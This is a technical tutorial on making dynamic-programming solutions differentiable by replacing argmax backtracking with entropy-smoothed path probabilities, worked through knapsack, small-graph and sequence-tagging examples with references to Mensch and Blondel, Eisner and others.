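# Replacing the argmax in dynamic-programming backtracking with path probabilities

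## How dynamic programming recovers a solution and why gradients stop there

Dynamic programming solves an optimization problem by first solving smaller versions of it and storing the results in a table. It works when the best answer to the whole problem contains the best answers to its parts. People use it to find the shortest route through a network, align two DNA sequences, or choose the most likely sequence of grammatical labels for a sentence. Much of the algorithmic research on natural language has gone into designing such programs, as Vieira (2023) recounts in *Automating the Analysis and Improvement of Dynamic Programming Algorithms*. In recent years, researchers have often combined these algorithms with neural networks. The neural network computes the scores, and the dynamic program finds the highest-scoring structure.

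A neural network learns from gradients, which measure how a small change in each of its internal numbers would change the final error. A dynamic program produces a best score and the solution that achieves it. Gradients pass through the score with little trouble, but they stop at the solution, which is often what people need.

### A knapsack worked by hand

In the knapsack problem, each item has a weight and a value, and the task is to choose the set of items with the highest total value whose total weight stays within a capacity. Take three items and a capacity of 3:

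| Item | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2.5 |

Three items have only eight subsets, so one could simply list them. Thirty items have more than a billion. Dynamic programming avoids the list by working out V(i, c), the best score obtainable from the first i items with capacity c, for every i and every c. Item i, with weight wᵢ and value vᵢ, either stays out or goes in:

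V(i, c) = max( V(i−1, c), vᵢ + V(i−1, c−wᵢ) )

If the item weighs more than c, it must be left out. With no items, every score is 0. *Differentiable Knapsack and Top-k Operators via Dynamic Programming* (Vivier-Ardisson, Parmentier and colleagues, 2026) starts from this recursion. The computation grows with the number of items times the capacity. With 30 items and a capacity of 100, the table has about 3,000 cells.

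For the small problem, the dynamic-programming table comes out as follows. The words in brackets record which option won wherever the item fitted.

| Items allowed | Capacity 0 | Capacity 1 | Capacity 2 | Capacity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 3 (take A) | 3 (take A) |
| A, B | 0 | 2 (take B) | 3 (skip B) | 5 (take B) |
| A, B, C | 0 | 2 | 3 (skip C) | 5 (skip C) |

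The two most important cells are in the last column, where the capacity is 3. When A and B are allowed, leaving B out keeps the score of 3 from the row above. Putting B in earns 2 and leaves 2 units of room, for which the best score in the row above is 3, so the total is 5. In the bottom row, leaving C out keeps that 5. Putting C in earns 2.5 and leaves one unit of room, worth 2, for a total of only 4.5, so C is left out.

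The bottom right cell now holds the best score, 5, but it doesn't show the full list of items that produces this score. We can recover the list from the notes in brackets. While max returns the largest of several numbers, argmax returns which of them was largest, and the record of that choice at one cell is a backpointer. Backtracking means following the backpointers from the last cell to the start. The last cell is marked "skip C", so we move straight up. The next is marked "take B", so we add B to the list and move up one row and one column to the left, because B used one unit of capacity. That cell is marked "take A", so we add A and move up one row and two columns to the left, which brings us to the start. The solution is {A, B}, with weight 3 and value 5.

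### A solution that moves in jumps

Suppose the value of C rises from 2.5 to 2.9. The total for taking C at the last cell rises from 4.5 to 4.9, which is less than 5, so backtracking still returns {A, B}. At 3.0 the two options tie. At 3.01 taking C is better, and C replaces A entirely, making the solution {B, C}.

The solution can be written as a mask with a 1 for each chosen item. This mask was (1, 1, 0) up to the tie and (0, 1, 1) just past it. Only six packings fit in this knapsack, counting the empty one, and each is optimal over some region of possible item values, so the mask is a piecewise constant function of those values. Its derivative is zero inside each region and does not exist at the border between two regions, where the mask jumps. Mensch and Blondel (2018), in *Differentiable Dynamic Programming for Structured Prediction and Attention*, state the general result that the best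 solution of a dynamic program is discontinuous and has "null or undefined derivatives".

The best score, by contrast, has no jumps. As a function of C's value v, it equals the larger of 5 and 2 + v, so it is flat up to v = 3, where it has a kink, and then rises with slope 1. Raising A's value from 3 to 3.1 raises the best score from 5 to 5.1, and raising B's value by 0.1 has the same effect. The slopes of the best score with respect to the three values are therefore (1, 1, 0), which is the mask itself. They match because a small enough change leaves the winning set in place, and the score of that set is the sum of its items' values. By Danskin's theorem, from 1966, the gradient of the best score equals the solution wherever the solution is unique.

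### What training needs

A natural use for a gradient through the solution is learning what items are worth from someone's choices. Suppose a network reads a description of each item and outputs a value for it. The knapsack program turns these values into a selection, and the only training data are an expert packer's selections. End-to-end training adjusts the network using the error in the program's selection, instead of first training the network separately on labeled values.

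The standard tool for this is backpropagation. Each step in the chain has a Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every input. Backpropagation starts with the slopes of the error with respect to the last output and carries them backward through the chain to the network's parameters. At each step it computes a vector-Jacobian product, Jᵀu, where J is the step's Jacobian and u is the vector of slopes at the step's output. The result is the vector of slopes at the step's input. Blondel and Roulet (2024) point out in their textbook, *The Elements of Differentiable Programming*, that a program can compute this product without writing out J. The forward and backward passes together take only about twice as much computation as running the function, but the program must keep the intermediate results in memory.

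Suppose the expert packed {B, C}, with mask (0, 1, 1), while the network's values of 3, 2 and 2.5 lead to (1, 1, 0). The squared error between the masks is 2. Its gradient with respect to the predicted mask is (2, 0, −2), so a descent step on the mask would reduce A and increase C. But the knapsack step's 3-by-3 Jacobian is all zeros, so the vector-Jacobian product is (0, 0, 0) and the network gets no correction. Even if C's value rises to 2.99, just below the point where the mask would become correct, the error is still 2 and the gradient is still zero.

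Training on the best score partly avoids this problem. The network's own best packing scores 5 and the expert's packing scores 4.5 under the same values, so one can train the network to reduce the gap of 0.5. The gradient of the gap with respect to the values is (1, 1, 0) − (0, 1, 1) = (1, 0, −1), so gradient descent lowers the value of A and raises the value of C. However, the network can also close the gap by setting every value to zero, without learning what the items are worth. A more serious limitation is that this method needs a correct selection to compare against. If the selection feeds another model, such as one that predicts sales, and the data contain only the sales, there is no expert packing to subtract, so the gradient has to go through the selection.

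### Backtracking as a backward pass

Since the mask is the gradient of the best score, backpropagation through the table ought to recover it, and it does. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues work through the derivation. Let Q(i, c) be 1 if the backpointer at a cell is "take" and 0 if the item stays out. Let E(i, c) be the slope of the final best score with respect to the score in that cell. The final cell has E = 1, and the other values follow from the row below:

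E(i, c) = E(i+1, c) · (1 − Q(i+1, c)) + E(i+1, c+wᵢ₊₁) · Q(i+1, c+wᵢ₊₁)

The two terms cover the only ways a cell's score can reach the end: item i+1 is left out at the same capacity or included at a larger one. A term drops out if it would need more than the full capacity. In the example, the 1 at the last cell moves straight up because Q is 0 there. It then moves up one row and left one column because B is included, and up one row and left two columns because A is included. E is therefore 1 in every cell on the backtracking route and 0 elsewhere. Summing E · Q along an item's row gives that item's entry in the mask, which is 1 for A and B and 0 for C.

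Backtracking computes the first derivative of the best score. Training through the solution requires differentiating again, and this second derivative fails because the entries of Q are zeros and ones that jump between the two values.

### The table as a graph

All of this applies beyond knapsacks. Mensch and Blondel treat every dynamic program as a search for the highest-scoring path through a directed acyclic graph, a set of nodes joined by one-way edges in which no path returns to its starting node. In the knapsack, each cell is a node. A "skip" edge scores 0 and a "take" edge scores the item's value. The six paths to the final cell correspond to the six packings that fit. B's value appears on several edges because B can be taken at capacity 1, 2 or 3, so its entry in the mask is a sum along a row.

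Number the nodes so that every edge runs from a lower number to a higher one, and write θᵢⱼ for the score of the edge from node j to node i. The best score at the start is 0, and at every later node it is

vᵢ = max over the parents j of i of ( θᵢⱼ + vⱼ )

Any path to node i is a path to one of its parents plus one more edge, and adding the same edge score to several paths does not change which of them is best. Dynamic programming therefore needs only the best path to each parent, so its work grows with the number of edges, while the number of paths can grow exponentially.

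A five-node graph from Niculae's lecture slides, *Dynamic Programming*, shows why the table is needed. Edges lead from node 1 to node 2 (score 10) and node 3 (score 15), from 2 to 4 (−5), from 3 to 4 (0), from 2 to 5 (20) and from 4 to 5 (10). Always taking the highest-scoring next edge leads through nodes 3 and 4 to node 5, with a total score of 25. The recurrence gives best scores of 10, 15 and 15 at nodes 2, 3 and 4, then takes the larger of 10 + 20 and 15 + 10 at node 5. The best score is therefore 30, and following the backpointers from node 5 gives the path through node 2.

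Sequence tagging gives each word in a sentence a tag, such as noun or verb. Its graph has one node for each pair of a word and a possible tag. An edge joins a tag on one word to a tag on the next, and its score measures how well the two tags go together and how well the second tag suits its word. For 20 words and 10 tags, there are 10²⁰ possible taggings but only 1,900 edges between neighboring words. The dynamic program for this graph is the Viterbi algorithm. Alignment matches up two sequences, such as two recordings. Each node in its graph is a pair of positions, one in each sequence, and each edge steps forward in one sequence or both. The nodes form a grid, and a path from the starting corner to the opposite one is an alignment.

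### Softer versions of max and argmax

The usual repair begins with two smooth functions. Log-sum-exp replaces max. For numbers u₁ to u_M it equals

γ · log( exp(u₁/γ) + … + exp(u_M/γ) )

where γ, the temperature, is a positive number that sets the strength of the smoothing. The result always lies between the true maximum and the maximum plus γ · log M, so it approaches the true maximum as γ goes to zero. Softmax replaces argmax. It gives option i the probability exp(uᵢ/γ) divided by the sum of all such terms. Blondel and Roulet consider the name a misnomer, since the function softens argmax and not max, and they write "softargmax" instead. The two functions stand in the same relation as best score and solution: softmax is the gradient of log-sum-exp.

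At the last cell of the knapsack, the two totals are 5 for skipping C and 4.5 for taking it. With γ = 1, log-sum-exp combines them into about 5.47, and softmax gives taking C a probability of 0.38. Raising C's value to 2.9, which had no effect before, now raises that probability to 0.48. Because the probability changes smoothly with C's value, it has a gradient that a network can learn from. Applying both functions at every cell of the table turns each backpointer into a soft backpointer, a set of probabilities over the earlier cells.

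If the temperature γ is too low, however, the gradient is again effectively zero for training. With C back at 2.5, the slope of its probability with respect to its value is about 0.24 at γ = 1, 0.07 at γ = 0.1 and 2 × 10⁻²⁰ at γ = 0.01.

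## Spreading probability over all paths instead of following one

A solution depends on choices at many nodes, and each choice determines which nodes come next, so softening one choice is not enough to soften the whole solution. Mensch and Blondel therefore replace the max at every node with a smooth function and store the resulting choice probabilities. They then send one unit of probability backward from the end node, dividing it at every node according to the stored probabilities. The amount that crosses an edge is the probability that the edge belongs to the solution, and it changes continuously with the scores.

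### The smoothed maximum

Taking the maximum of the numbers x₁ to xₖ amounts to a small optimization problem. Give each number a probability, q₁ to qₖ, and make the average q₁x₁ + … + qₖxₖ as large as possible. The best choice puts all the probability on the largest number, so the best average is the maximum. The smoothed maximum comes from the same problem with a penalty Ω on the probabilities:

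max_Ω(x) = max over q of ( q₁x₁ + … + qₖxₖ − Ω(q) )

Mensch and Blondel require Ω to be strongly convex, meaning it curves upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction. Exactly one set of probabilities is then optimal, and it varies continuously with the numbers. By Danskin's theorem, these optimal probabilities are the gradient of the smoothed maximum.

The most common penalty is γ times q₁ log q₁ + … + qₖ log qₖ, the negative of Shannon's entropy. Entropy measures how uncertain a choice is, from 0 when one option has probability 1 to log k when all k options are equally likely. Subtracting the penalty therefore rewards uncertainty. The maximum then becomes the log-sum-exp function, whose gradient is softmax.

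The last cell of the knapsack, with totals of 5 and 4.5, shows the tradeoff between average total and entropy at γ = 1. Choosing 5 with certainty gives an average of 5 and no entropy, for a sum of 5. Choosing it with probability 0.62 lowers the average to 4.81 but adds 0.66 of entropy, which gives the highest possible sum, 5.47.

### A forward pass and a backward pass

With the nodes numbered as before, from 1 at the start to n at the end, the forward pass is the recursion for the best score with the smoothed maximum in it:

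v₁ = 0

vᵢ = max_Ω over the parents j of i of ( θᵢⱼ + vⱼ )

At each node, the program also stores the gradient of the smoothed maximum, a probability qᵢⱼ for each parent j. These probabilities are the soft backpointer of node i. With the entropy penalty they are

qᵢⱼ = exp( (θᵢⱼ + vⱼ − vᵢ) / γ )

The backward pass starts with a mass of 1 at the end node and visits the nodes in reverse order. Write eᵢ for the mass at node i and eᵢⱼ for the mass that crosses the edge between i and its parent j:

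eₙ = 1

eᵢⱼ = eᵢ · qᵢⱼ

eⱼ = the sum of eᵢⱼ over the children i of j

Every child has a higher number than its parent, so the masses of node j's children are all final by the time the program reaches j.

In the five-node graph from Niculae's slides, the three paths from start to end score 30, 25 and 15. These scores are far apart, so the split of probability among the paths is easier to see at a temperature of γ = 5 than at γ = 1.

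| Node | Smoothed score | Soft backpointer | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (start) | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | node 1: 1 | 0.7405 |
| 3 | 15 | node 1: 1 | 0.2595 |
| 4 | 15.6 | node 2: 0.1192, node 3: 0.8808 | 0.2946 |
| 5 | 31.7 | node 2: 0.7054, node 4: 0.2946 | 1 |

Node 5 sends 0.7054 of its probability mass to node 2 and 0.2946 to node 4. Node 4 sends most of its share to node 3 and the remaining 0.0351 to node 2, bringing node 2's total to 0.7405. All of the mass then reaches node 1.

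Each pass handles every edge once, so the running time is proportional to the number of edges, as in the ordinary dynamic program. The main extra requirement is memory to store one probability per edge until the backward pass.

In the knapsack problem, a cell has at most two parents, so its soft backpointer is a single number Q, the probability of taking the item. The masses then follow the formula for E in the previous section, except that Q can be a fraction instead of only 0 or 1. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues compute their smooth knapsack mask this way.

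### Why the masses are both a gradient and an average

The edge masses form the gradient of vₙ, the smoothed best score. The score θᵢⱼ enters the computation only at node i, where a small increase in it raises vᵢ by qᵢⱼ times as much. The derivative of vₙ with respect to θᵢⱼ is therefore qᵢⱼ times the derivative of vₙ with respect to vᵢ, called the slope at i. Node j affects vₙ only through its children, and a small increase in vⱼ raises the value at each child i by qᵢⱼ times as much. The slope at j is therefore the sum, over its children i, of qᵢⱼ times the slope at i. The slope at the end node is 1. The node masses have the same starting value and follow the same recursion, so they equal the slopes, and each edge mass eᵢⱼ is the derivative of vₙ with respect to θᵢⱼ.

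The mass at each node is also the probability that a random walk visits it. The walk starts at the end node and moves from node i to parent j with probability qᵢⱼ. Because the graph has no cycles, the walk never visits a node twice and always finishes at node 1. It can therefore reach j from only one child, so the probability of visiting j is the sum, over j's children i, of the probability of visiting i times qᵢⱼ. This is the same recursion that the masses satisfy.

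Each path can be written as a table with a 1 for every edge on the path and a 0 for every other edge. If we average these tables over many random walks, each entry approaches the probability that a walk crosses that edge. The table of these probabilities, the edge masses, is therefore the expected path. Mensch and Blondel's central proposition is that the gradient of the smoothed best score equals this expected path.

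As the temperature falls toward zero, each soft backpointer on the best path moves all its probability to the best choice, provided that the best path is unique. All the mass then follows that path, and backpropagation becomes backtracking, as Blondel and Roulet show step by step for the Viterbi algorithm. If C is worth exactly 3 in the knapsack, however, {A, B} and {B, C} tie with a score of 5. Backtracking returns one of them, depending on how the program breaks ties, while the entropy-smoothed mask approaches (0.5, 1, 0.5).

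Mensch and Blondel also prove that the smoothed best score is a convex function of the edge scores. The smoothed maximum is convex and never falls when one of its inputs rises, and nesting such functions keeps the result convex. When the correct path is known, the smoothed best score minus that path's score is therefore a convex training loss. The loss is convex in the edge scores but generally not in the parameters of the network that produces them. Training on the expected path itself needs one more derivative, the path gradient.

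### The knapsack at temperature 1

The three-item knapsack (weights 2, 1 and 2, values 3, 2 and 2.5, capacity 3) is small enough to check by hand. With γ = 1 and the entropy penalty, the forward pass gives these smoothed scores. The numbers in brackets are the probabilities of taking the row's last item, shown only where that item fits.

| Items allowed | Capacity 0 | Capacity 1 | Capacity 2 | Capacity 3 |
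|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 3.049 (0.953) | 3.049 (0.953) |
| A, B | 0 | 2.127 (0.881) | 3.349 (0.259) | 5.176 (0.881) |
| A, B, C | 0 | 2.127 | 3.705 (0.300) | 5.632 (0.366) |

At the last cell, skipping C gives 5.176, the entry directly above. Taking C gives 4.627, which is C's value of 2.5 plus 2.127 for the one remaining unit of capacity. Softmax turns the difference of 0.549 into a probability of 0.366 for taking C. The previous section found 0.38 for the same cell because it compared the hard totals, 5 and 4.5, before smoothing the earlier cells changed them.

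The backward pass puts a mass of 1 in the last cell and moves it up the table.

| Items allowed | Capacity 0 | Capacity 1 | Capacity 2 | Capacity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.854 | 0.116 | 0.026 | 0.004 |
| A | 0.323 | 0.044 | 0.558 | 0.076 |
| A, B | 0 | 0.366 | 0 | 0.634 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

From the last cell, 0.366 of the mass takes C and moves to capacity 1, and 0.634 skips C and stays at capacity 3. In the next row up, the probability of taking B is 0.881 at both cells. The mass at capacity 3 therefore splits into 0.558 that takes B and moves to capacity 2, and 0.076 that skips B and stays at capacity 3. The mass at capacity 1 splits into 0.323 that takes B and moves to capacity 0, and 0.044 that skips B and stays at capacity 1.

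Only the cells at capacities 2 and 3 have room for A. In each, the probability of taking A is 0.953, which sends 0.532 and 0.072 through the two "take A" edges. The top row gives the probability of each amount of leftover capacity. The packing fills the knapsack with probability 0.854.

Adding the probabilities of the "take" edges in each row gives the probability that the row's item is in the packing. This is 0.532 + 0.072 = 0.604 for A, 0.558 + 0.323 = 0.881 for B, and 0.366 for C, compared with 1, 1, and 0 in the hard mask.

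Direct enumeration gives the same answer. Under the Gibbs distribution, the probability of each packing is proportional to exp(value/γ), which is simply exp(value) here.

| Packing | Value | exp(value) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 1.00 | 0.004 |
| {B} | 2 | 7.39 | 0.026 |
| {C} | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.044 |
| {A} | 3 | 20.09 | 0.072 |
| {B, C} | 4.5 | 90.02 | 0.323 |
| {A, B} | 5 | 148.41 | 0.532 |
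| total | | 279.09 | 1 |

The packings that contain A have probabilities 0.072 and 0.532, which add up to 0.604. The logarithm of 279.09 is 5.632, the number in the last cell of the forward table. Raising C's value by 0.01 raises the smoothed best score by 0.0037, which matches the gradient of 0.366 times 0.01 after rounding.

### Smoothing at each node or over whole paths

The recursion smooths one node at a time, while the enumeration compares complete packings. They agree because of the entropy penalty. Multiply the soft backpointers exp((θᵢⱼ + vⱼ − vᵢ)/γ) along any path. The score of every node in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. What remains is

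probability of a path = exp( (score of the path − vₙ) / γ )

For {A, B} this is exp(5 − 5.632), or 0.532. The probabilities of all paths add up to 1, so vₙ must equal γ times the logarithm of the sum of exp(score/γ) over all paths, which is log-sum-exp applied once to the complete list.

The underlying property is that log-sum-exp is associative, so combining three numbers at once gives the same result as combining two of them and then combining that result with the third. This holds because the entropy of a two-stage choice is the entropy of the first stage plus the average entropy of the second. For three equally likely options, the total entropy is log 3, or 1.099. If the first stage decides between the third option and the other two, it contributes 0.637. The second stage is an even split with entropy 0.693 and is needed two thirds of the time, so it contributes 0.462.

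The squared penalty ½(q₁² + … + qₖ² − 1), which can give some options a probability of exactly zero, behaves differently. It can give equally good paths unequal probabilities solely because of where the graph joins them. If three paths all score 0, smoothing over them together gives each path a probability of 1/3, and the smoothed score is 0.33. If instead the first two paths meet at one node and the third joins them at the next, the first node gets a smoothed score of 1/4. At the next node, smoothing over 1/4 and 0 gives the pair a combined probability of 5/8. The first two paths therefore have a probability of 5/16 each, the third has 3/8, and the smoothed score is 0.39.

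Mensch and Blondel prove that entropy is the only nonzero separable penalty that avoids this. A separable penalty applies the same function to each probability and adds up the results. Requiring the one-stage and two-stage penalties to match gives an equation that information theorists had already solved, and its solutions are the multiples of q log q.

They also state that smoothing over whole paths never gives a lower score than smoothing at each node. In the example above, however, whole-path smoothing gives the lower score, 0.33 against 0.39. Dropping the constant −1 from the penalty reverses the order, with −0.17 for whole paths and −0.36 for smoothing at each node. The inequality therefore depends on a constant that has no effect on a single choice but adds up over several nodes.

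For penalties other than entropy, Mensch and Blondel still smooth at each node, because smoothing over whole paths would generally require an exponentially long list. Smoothing at each node always takes one operation per edge, keeps the score convex and defines a random walk whose average is the gradient. The drawback is that the probabilities depend on the layout of the graph.

Even with entropy regularization, averaging over all solutions can be intractable when finding the best one is fast. *Smoothing/Regularization Techniques for Probabilistic and Structured Classification* (Blondel, 2018) gives the example of the assignment problem, which matches each worker to one job and each job to one worker. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment efficiently, but the average over all assignments is intractable. Dynamic programs avoid this difficulty because the recursion that finds the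 best path can also compute sums over all paths.

### How far the smoothed score can rise

With entropy, the smoothed best score is never below the true one. The formula for a path's probability also gives the size of the gap, which is −γ times the logarithm of the best path's probability. In the knapsack, this is −log 0.532, or 0.632. The best path is at least as probable as any other, so among D paths its probability is at least 1/D. It follows that

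true best score ≤ smoothed best score ≤ true best score + γ · log D

The gap reaches its upper limit when all paths have the same score. At γ = 1, this limit is log 6, or 1.79, for the six packings and 46 for the 10²⁰ taggings of a 20-word sentence. Mensch and Blondel's general bound, which also covers other penalties, adds an allowance for every node after the first. With entropy, it is about 1,067 for the 202 nodes of the tagging graph, so counting paths gives a much tighter limit.

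The temperature determines how much of this room the smoothing uses:

| γ | Probability of {A, B} | Mask (A, B, C) | Smoothed best score | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.993, 1.000, 0.007 | 5.001 | 5.18 |
| 1 | 0.532 | 0.604, 0.881, 0.366 | 5.632 | 6.79 |
| 10 | 0.204 | 0.371, 0.550, 0.353 | 20.88 | 22.92 |

At γ = 10, the entropy reward accounts for most of the smoothed score, and the six packings are close to equally likely. As the temperature γ rises further, the mask approaches (1/3, 1/2, 1/3), the share of packings that contain each item. At γ = 0.1, the mask is nearly the same as the hard mask.

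### Older forms of the same computation

For the entropy penalty, the two passes were in use long before neural networks took them up. Blondel and Roulet trace the forward-backward algorithm for sequences to work by Baum and Petrie in 1966. At γ = 1, it replaces every score by its exponential, so that log-sum-exp becomes ordinary addition and adding a score becomes multiplication. One pass computes α, the total of exp(score) over all partial paths from the start to a node. Another computes β, the same total from a node to the end. With Z for the total over complete paths, the probability of the edge from j to i is

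α(j) · exp(θᵢⱼ) · β(i) / Z

For taking B at capacity 3, this is 21.09 × 7.39 × 1 / 279.09, or 0.558, as in the table of masses. The α and β passes don't depend on each other, so they can run in parallel. Their totals can exceed the limit of a standard 64-bit floating-point number, just above exp(709), so programs usually work with logarithms. Mensch and Blondel's backward pass can start only after the forward pass finishes, but it uses only numbers between 0 and 1.

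Replacing maximum and addition with addition and multiplication swaps one semiring for another. A semiring is a set of values with two operations that behave like addition and multiplication, except that subtraction need not exist. In a dynamic program, the "addition" combines alternative paths and the "multiplication" extends a path by one edge. *Semiring Parsing* (Goodman, 1999) used semirings to unify algorithms for parsing, the task of finding the grammatical structure of a sentence. It used the same recursion for several problems and changed only the two operations.

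Changing the operations also works for the knapsack. With "or" and "and", the recursion determines whether any packing fits. With ordinary addition and multiplication, and every edge set to 1, it counts the six packings. With edges set to exp(score), it returns 279.09, and with max and addition it returns 5. In a similar example from Vieira, replacing min and addition with max and multiplication turns three short rules for the minimum-weight path through a graph into the Viterbi algorithm.

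Changing the operations did not give Goodman the "outside" totals, which correspond to β here and cover everything beyond a given part of the solution. They needed a separate procedure. Eisner (2016), in *Inside-Outside and Forward-Backward Algorithms Are Just Backprop*, explains how to get them automatically. The derivative of log Z with respect to a part's score equals the expected number of times that part appears in the solution, because differentiating log Z multiplies the part's count in each solution by that solution's probability, exp(score)/Z, and sums the products. A program that computes log Z therefore needs only standard backpropagation to produce the expected counts. In Eisner's words, computational linguists had been "back-propagating through their arithmetic circuits for a long time without realizing it".

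Eisner credits several earlier versions of the idea, including Darwiche's for graphical models in 2003 and a 2009 paper with Li that connects expected counts to gradients. The tutorial also describes the masses as the probabilities that a random walk reaches each part of the graph. Mensch and Blondel extended the argument to penalties other than entropy, where Z no longer describes the distribution, and derived an efficient way to compute the second derivative.

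The identity also gives a practical test for any algorithm that computes the averages. Its running time should not grow faster with input size than that of the algorithm for Z, because the backward pass takes at most twice as many operations as computing Z. Eisner mentions a published parsing method that failed this test. It computed Z in time proportional to the cube of the sentence length, but computing the averages took time proportional to the fifth power.

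Software libraries now use the same principle. *Torch-Struct* (2020) implements each type of structure with a single function for log Z and computes the rest by automatic differentiation. *Fast and General Automatic Differentiation for Finite-State Methods* (2026) extends the forward and backward passes to graphs with cycles, where a path can go around a loop any number of times and the recursion has to converge.

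### An average of paths is usually not a path

The mask (0.604, 0.881, 0.366) is a weighted average of packings and not itself a packing, because each item must be either in the knapsack or left out. In the five-node graph, the expected path splits at the start, with 0.74 on one edge and 0.26 on the other. Blondel's slides call the set of all such averages the marginal polytope. For the knapsack, it is a solid with six corners, one for each packing, and the smoothed mask is a point inside it. With the entropy penalty, every path has nonzero probability at any positive temperature, so the expected path matches a single path only if the graph has just one.

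An average keeps some properties of the solutions. The average weight of the packing is 2 × 0.604 + 0.881 + 2 × 0.366 = 2.82, which is within the capacity of 3. But the mask does not record which items go together, and converting it back into a packing can give a poor result. If C is worth 3, so that A and C are equally good, and γ stays at 1, the mask becomes (0.488, 0.881, 0.488). Rounding each number to 0 or 1 leaves only B, which is worth 2, while the best packing is worth 5.

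Choosing each item independently with its own probability is no better. With C back at 2.5, this method would pick A and C together about 22 percent of the time (0.604 × 0.366), and every packing that contains both is too heavy. The random walk always returns a valid packing, because each step depends on the remaining capacity, and it returns {A, B} on 53 percent of its runs. But a single walk still produces a mask of zeros and ones, so ordinary backpropagation cannot pass through it.

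## Tagging sentences and the gradients that reach the scores

In sequence tagging, the training data usually include the correct tag for every word, so a network can learn by raising the score of the correct tagging relative to the smoothed best score. This requires only the value gradient, which is the expected path that the backward pass already computes. Other training setups compare the expected path with the correct tags or feed it into another layer. These require the path gradient, the derivative of the expected path, which takes about twice as much computation and can vanish at temperatures where the value gradient works well.

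### Training on the score

Take the two-word sentence "Time flies", with noun and verb as the only tags. Suppose a noun tag scores 1 on either word, a noun followed by a verb earns another 2, a verb followed by a noun earns another 1, and everything else scores 0. At γ = 1, the four taggings have these probabilities:

| "Time" | "flies" | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| noun | noun | 2 | 0.206 |
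| noun | verb | 3 | 0.560 |
| verb | noun | 2 | 0.206 |
| verb | verb | 0 | 0.028 |

The smoothed best score is 3.580. If noun–verb is the correct tagging, the training loss is this score minus the tagging's own score, 3.580 − 3 = 0.580. The loss equals −log 0.560, where 0.560 is the probability of the correct tagging, so reducing the loss makes that tagging more probable. A model trained with this loss is a conditional random field (CRF), which Lafferty, McCallum and Pereira introduced in 2001.

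The gradient of this loss is the expected path minus the correct path. "Time" is a noun with probability 0.766, so the gradient for that tag's score is 0.766 − 1 = −0.234. The gradient is 0.588 − 1 = −0.412 for the verb tag on "flies" and 0.560 − 1 = −0.440 for the noun–verb pair. Gradient descent raises all three scores and lowers those of the wrong tags, and the gradients approach zero only as the probability of the correct tagging approaches 1.

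The same loss works with other penalties, but Mensch and Blondel point out that with the squared penalty, minimizing the loss is no longer equivalent to maximizing the probability of the correct tagging.

### Training on the expected path

We can also define the loss word by word, as the sum of the negative log probabilities of the correct tags. For "Time flies", this is −log 0.766 − log 0.588 = 0.798. To reduce this loss in training, we need to compute how each tag's probability changes with every score in the graph.

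With the entropy penalty, the answer takes only a few steps. Pick two edges, a and b, and write e(a) and e(b) for their masses. If the score of b rises slightly, the score of every path that includes b rises by the same amount, and the smoothed best score vₙ rises e(b) times as much. A path's probability is exp((score − vₙ)/γ), so it changes at a rate of

- probability × (1 − e(b)) / γ if the path includes b
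- probability × (0 − e(b)) / γ if it does not

The mass e(a) is the total probability of the paths that include a. Adding up the rates for those paths gives

∂e(a)/∂θ(b) = ( P(a and b) − e(a) · e(b) ) / γ

where P(a and b) is the probability that one path includes both edges. The expression in brackets is the covariance of the two edges under the Gibbs distribution. It is positive if the edges tend to occur together, negative if they tend to exclude each other and zero if they are independent. For an edge and its own score, it is e(a) · (1 − e(a)). The formula also holds for tags and knapsack items, because their probabilities are sums of edge masses.

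In "Time flies", the covariance between tagging "Time" as a noun and tagging "flies" as a verb is 0.560 − 0.766 × 0.588 = 0.110. Raising the verb score on "flies" by 0.1 therefore raises the probability that "Time" is a noun by about 0.011. If all pairs of tags scored 0, the two words' tags would be independent, and an error on one word would not correct the other word's scores.

### Why cooling first strengthens the gradient and then removes it

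In the three-item knapsack, A and C never fit together, so P(A and C) is 0. The derivative of A's inclusion probability with respect to C's value is therefore −P(A) · P(C) / γ, which is −0.604 × 0.366 ≈ −0.22 at γ = 1. B fits beside A, beside C or alone, so changing its value doesn't affect the inclusion probabilities of A and C.

The table below shows this derivative at several temperatures. The last two columns use the earlier example, in which the expert packed {B, C} but the network's values favor {A, B}. They show the gradient of two training losses with respect to C's value. The first loss is the squared error between the smoothed mask and the expert's mask, which needs the path gradient. The second is the smoothed best score minus the score of the expert's packing, which needs only the value gradient. A negative gradient means that training raises C's value, as it should.

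| γ | Derivative of A's inclusion with respect to C's value | Gradient for C, squared error on the mask | Gradient for C, loss on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.013 | −0.039 | −0.65 |
| 1 | −0.22 | −0.56 | −0.63 |
| 0.5 | −0.39 | −1.15 | −0.73 |
| 0.25 | −0.42 | −1.48 | −0.88 |
| 0.1 | −0.066 | −0.26 | −0.99 |
| 0.05 | −0.0009 | −0.0036 | −1.00 |

Lowering the temperature γ has two opposite effects on the derivative. Dividing by a smaller γ increases its magnitude, because the same change in value shifts the probabilities further. But C's probability also shrinks, because {A, B} is worth 0.5 more than {B, C}, and this reduces the magnitude. At low temperatures, C's probability is roughly exp(−0.5/γ). The division has the larger effect until γ falls to about 0.32, where the derivative reaches its largest magnitude, at −0.45. Below that, the drop in probability has the larger effect.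 For example, lowering γ from 0.1 to 0.05 doubles 1/γ but cuts C's probability from 0.0067 to 0.000045.

When two solutions compete, the derivative is largest in magnitude at a temperature of about 0.65 times the difference between their scores, so no single temperature suits every training example. If C were worth 3, so that {A, B} and {B, C} tied, the derivative at γ = 0.05 would be −5 instead of −0.0009. As the temperature falls, the path gradient concentrates on near-ties, and examples the network gets wrong by a wide margin receive almost no correction.

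A sensible starting temperature γ is thus comparable to the typical score difference between competing solutions. Lowering γ during training brings the averages closer to discrete solutions, but this should wait until the network has corrected its largest errors. The network can also sharpen the distribution by scaling up its scores. Only the ratio of score to temperature affects the probabilities, so multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing γ by ten.

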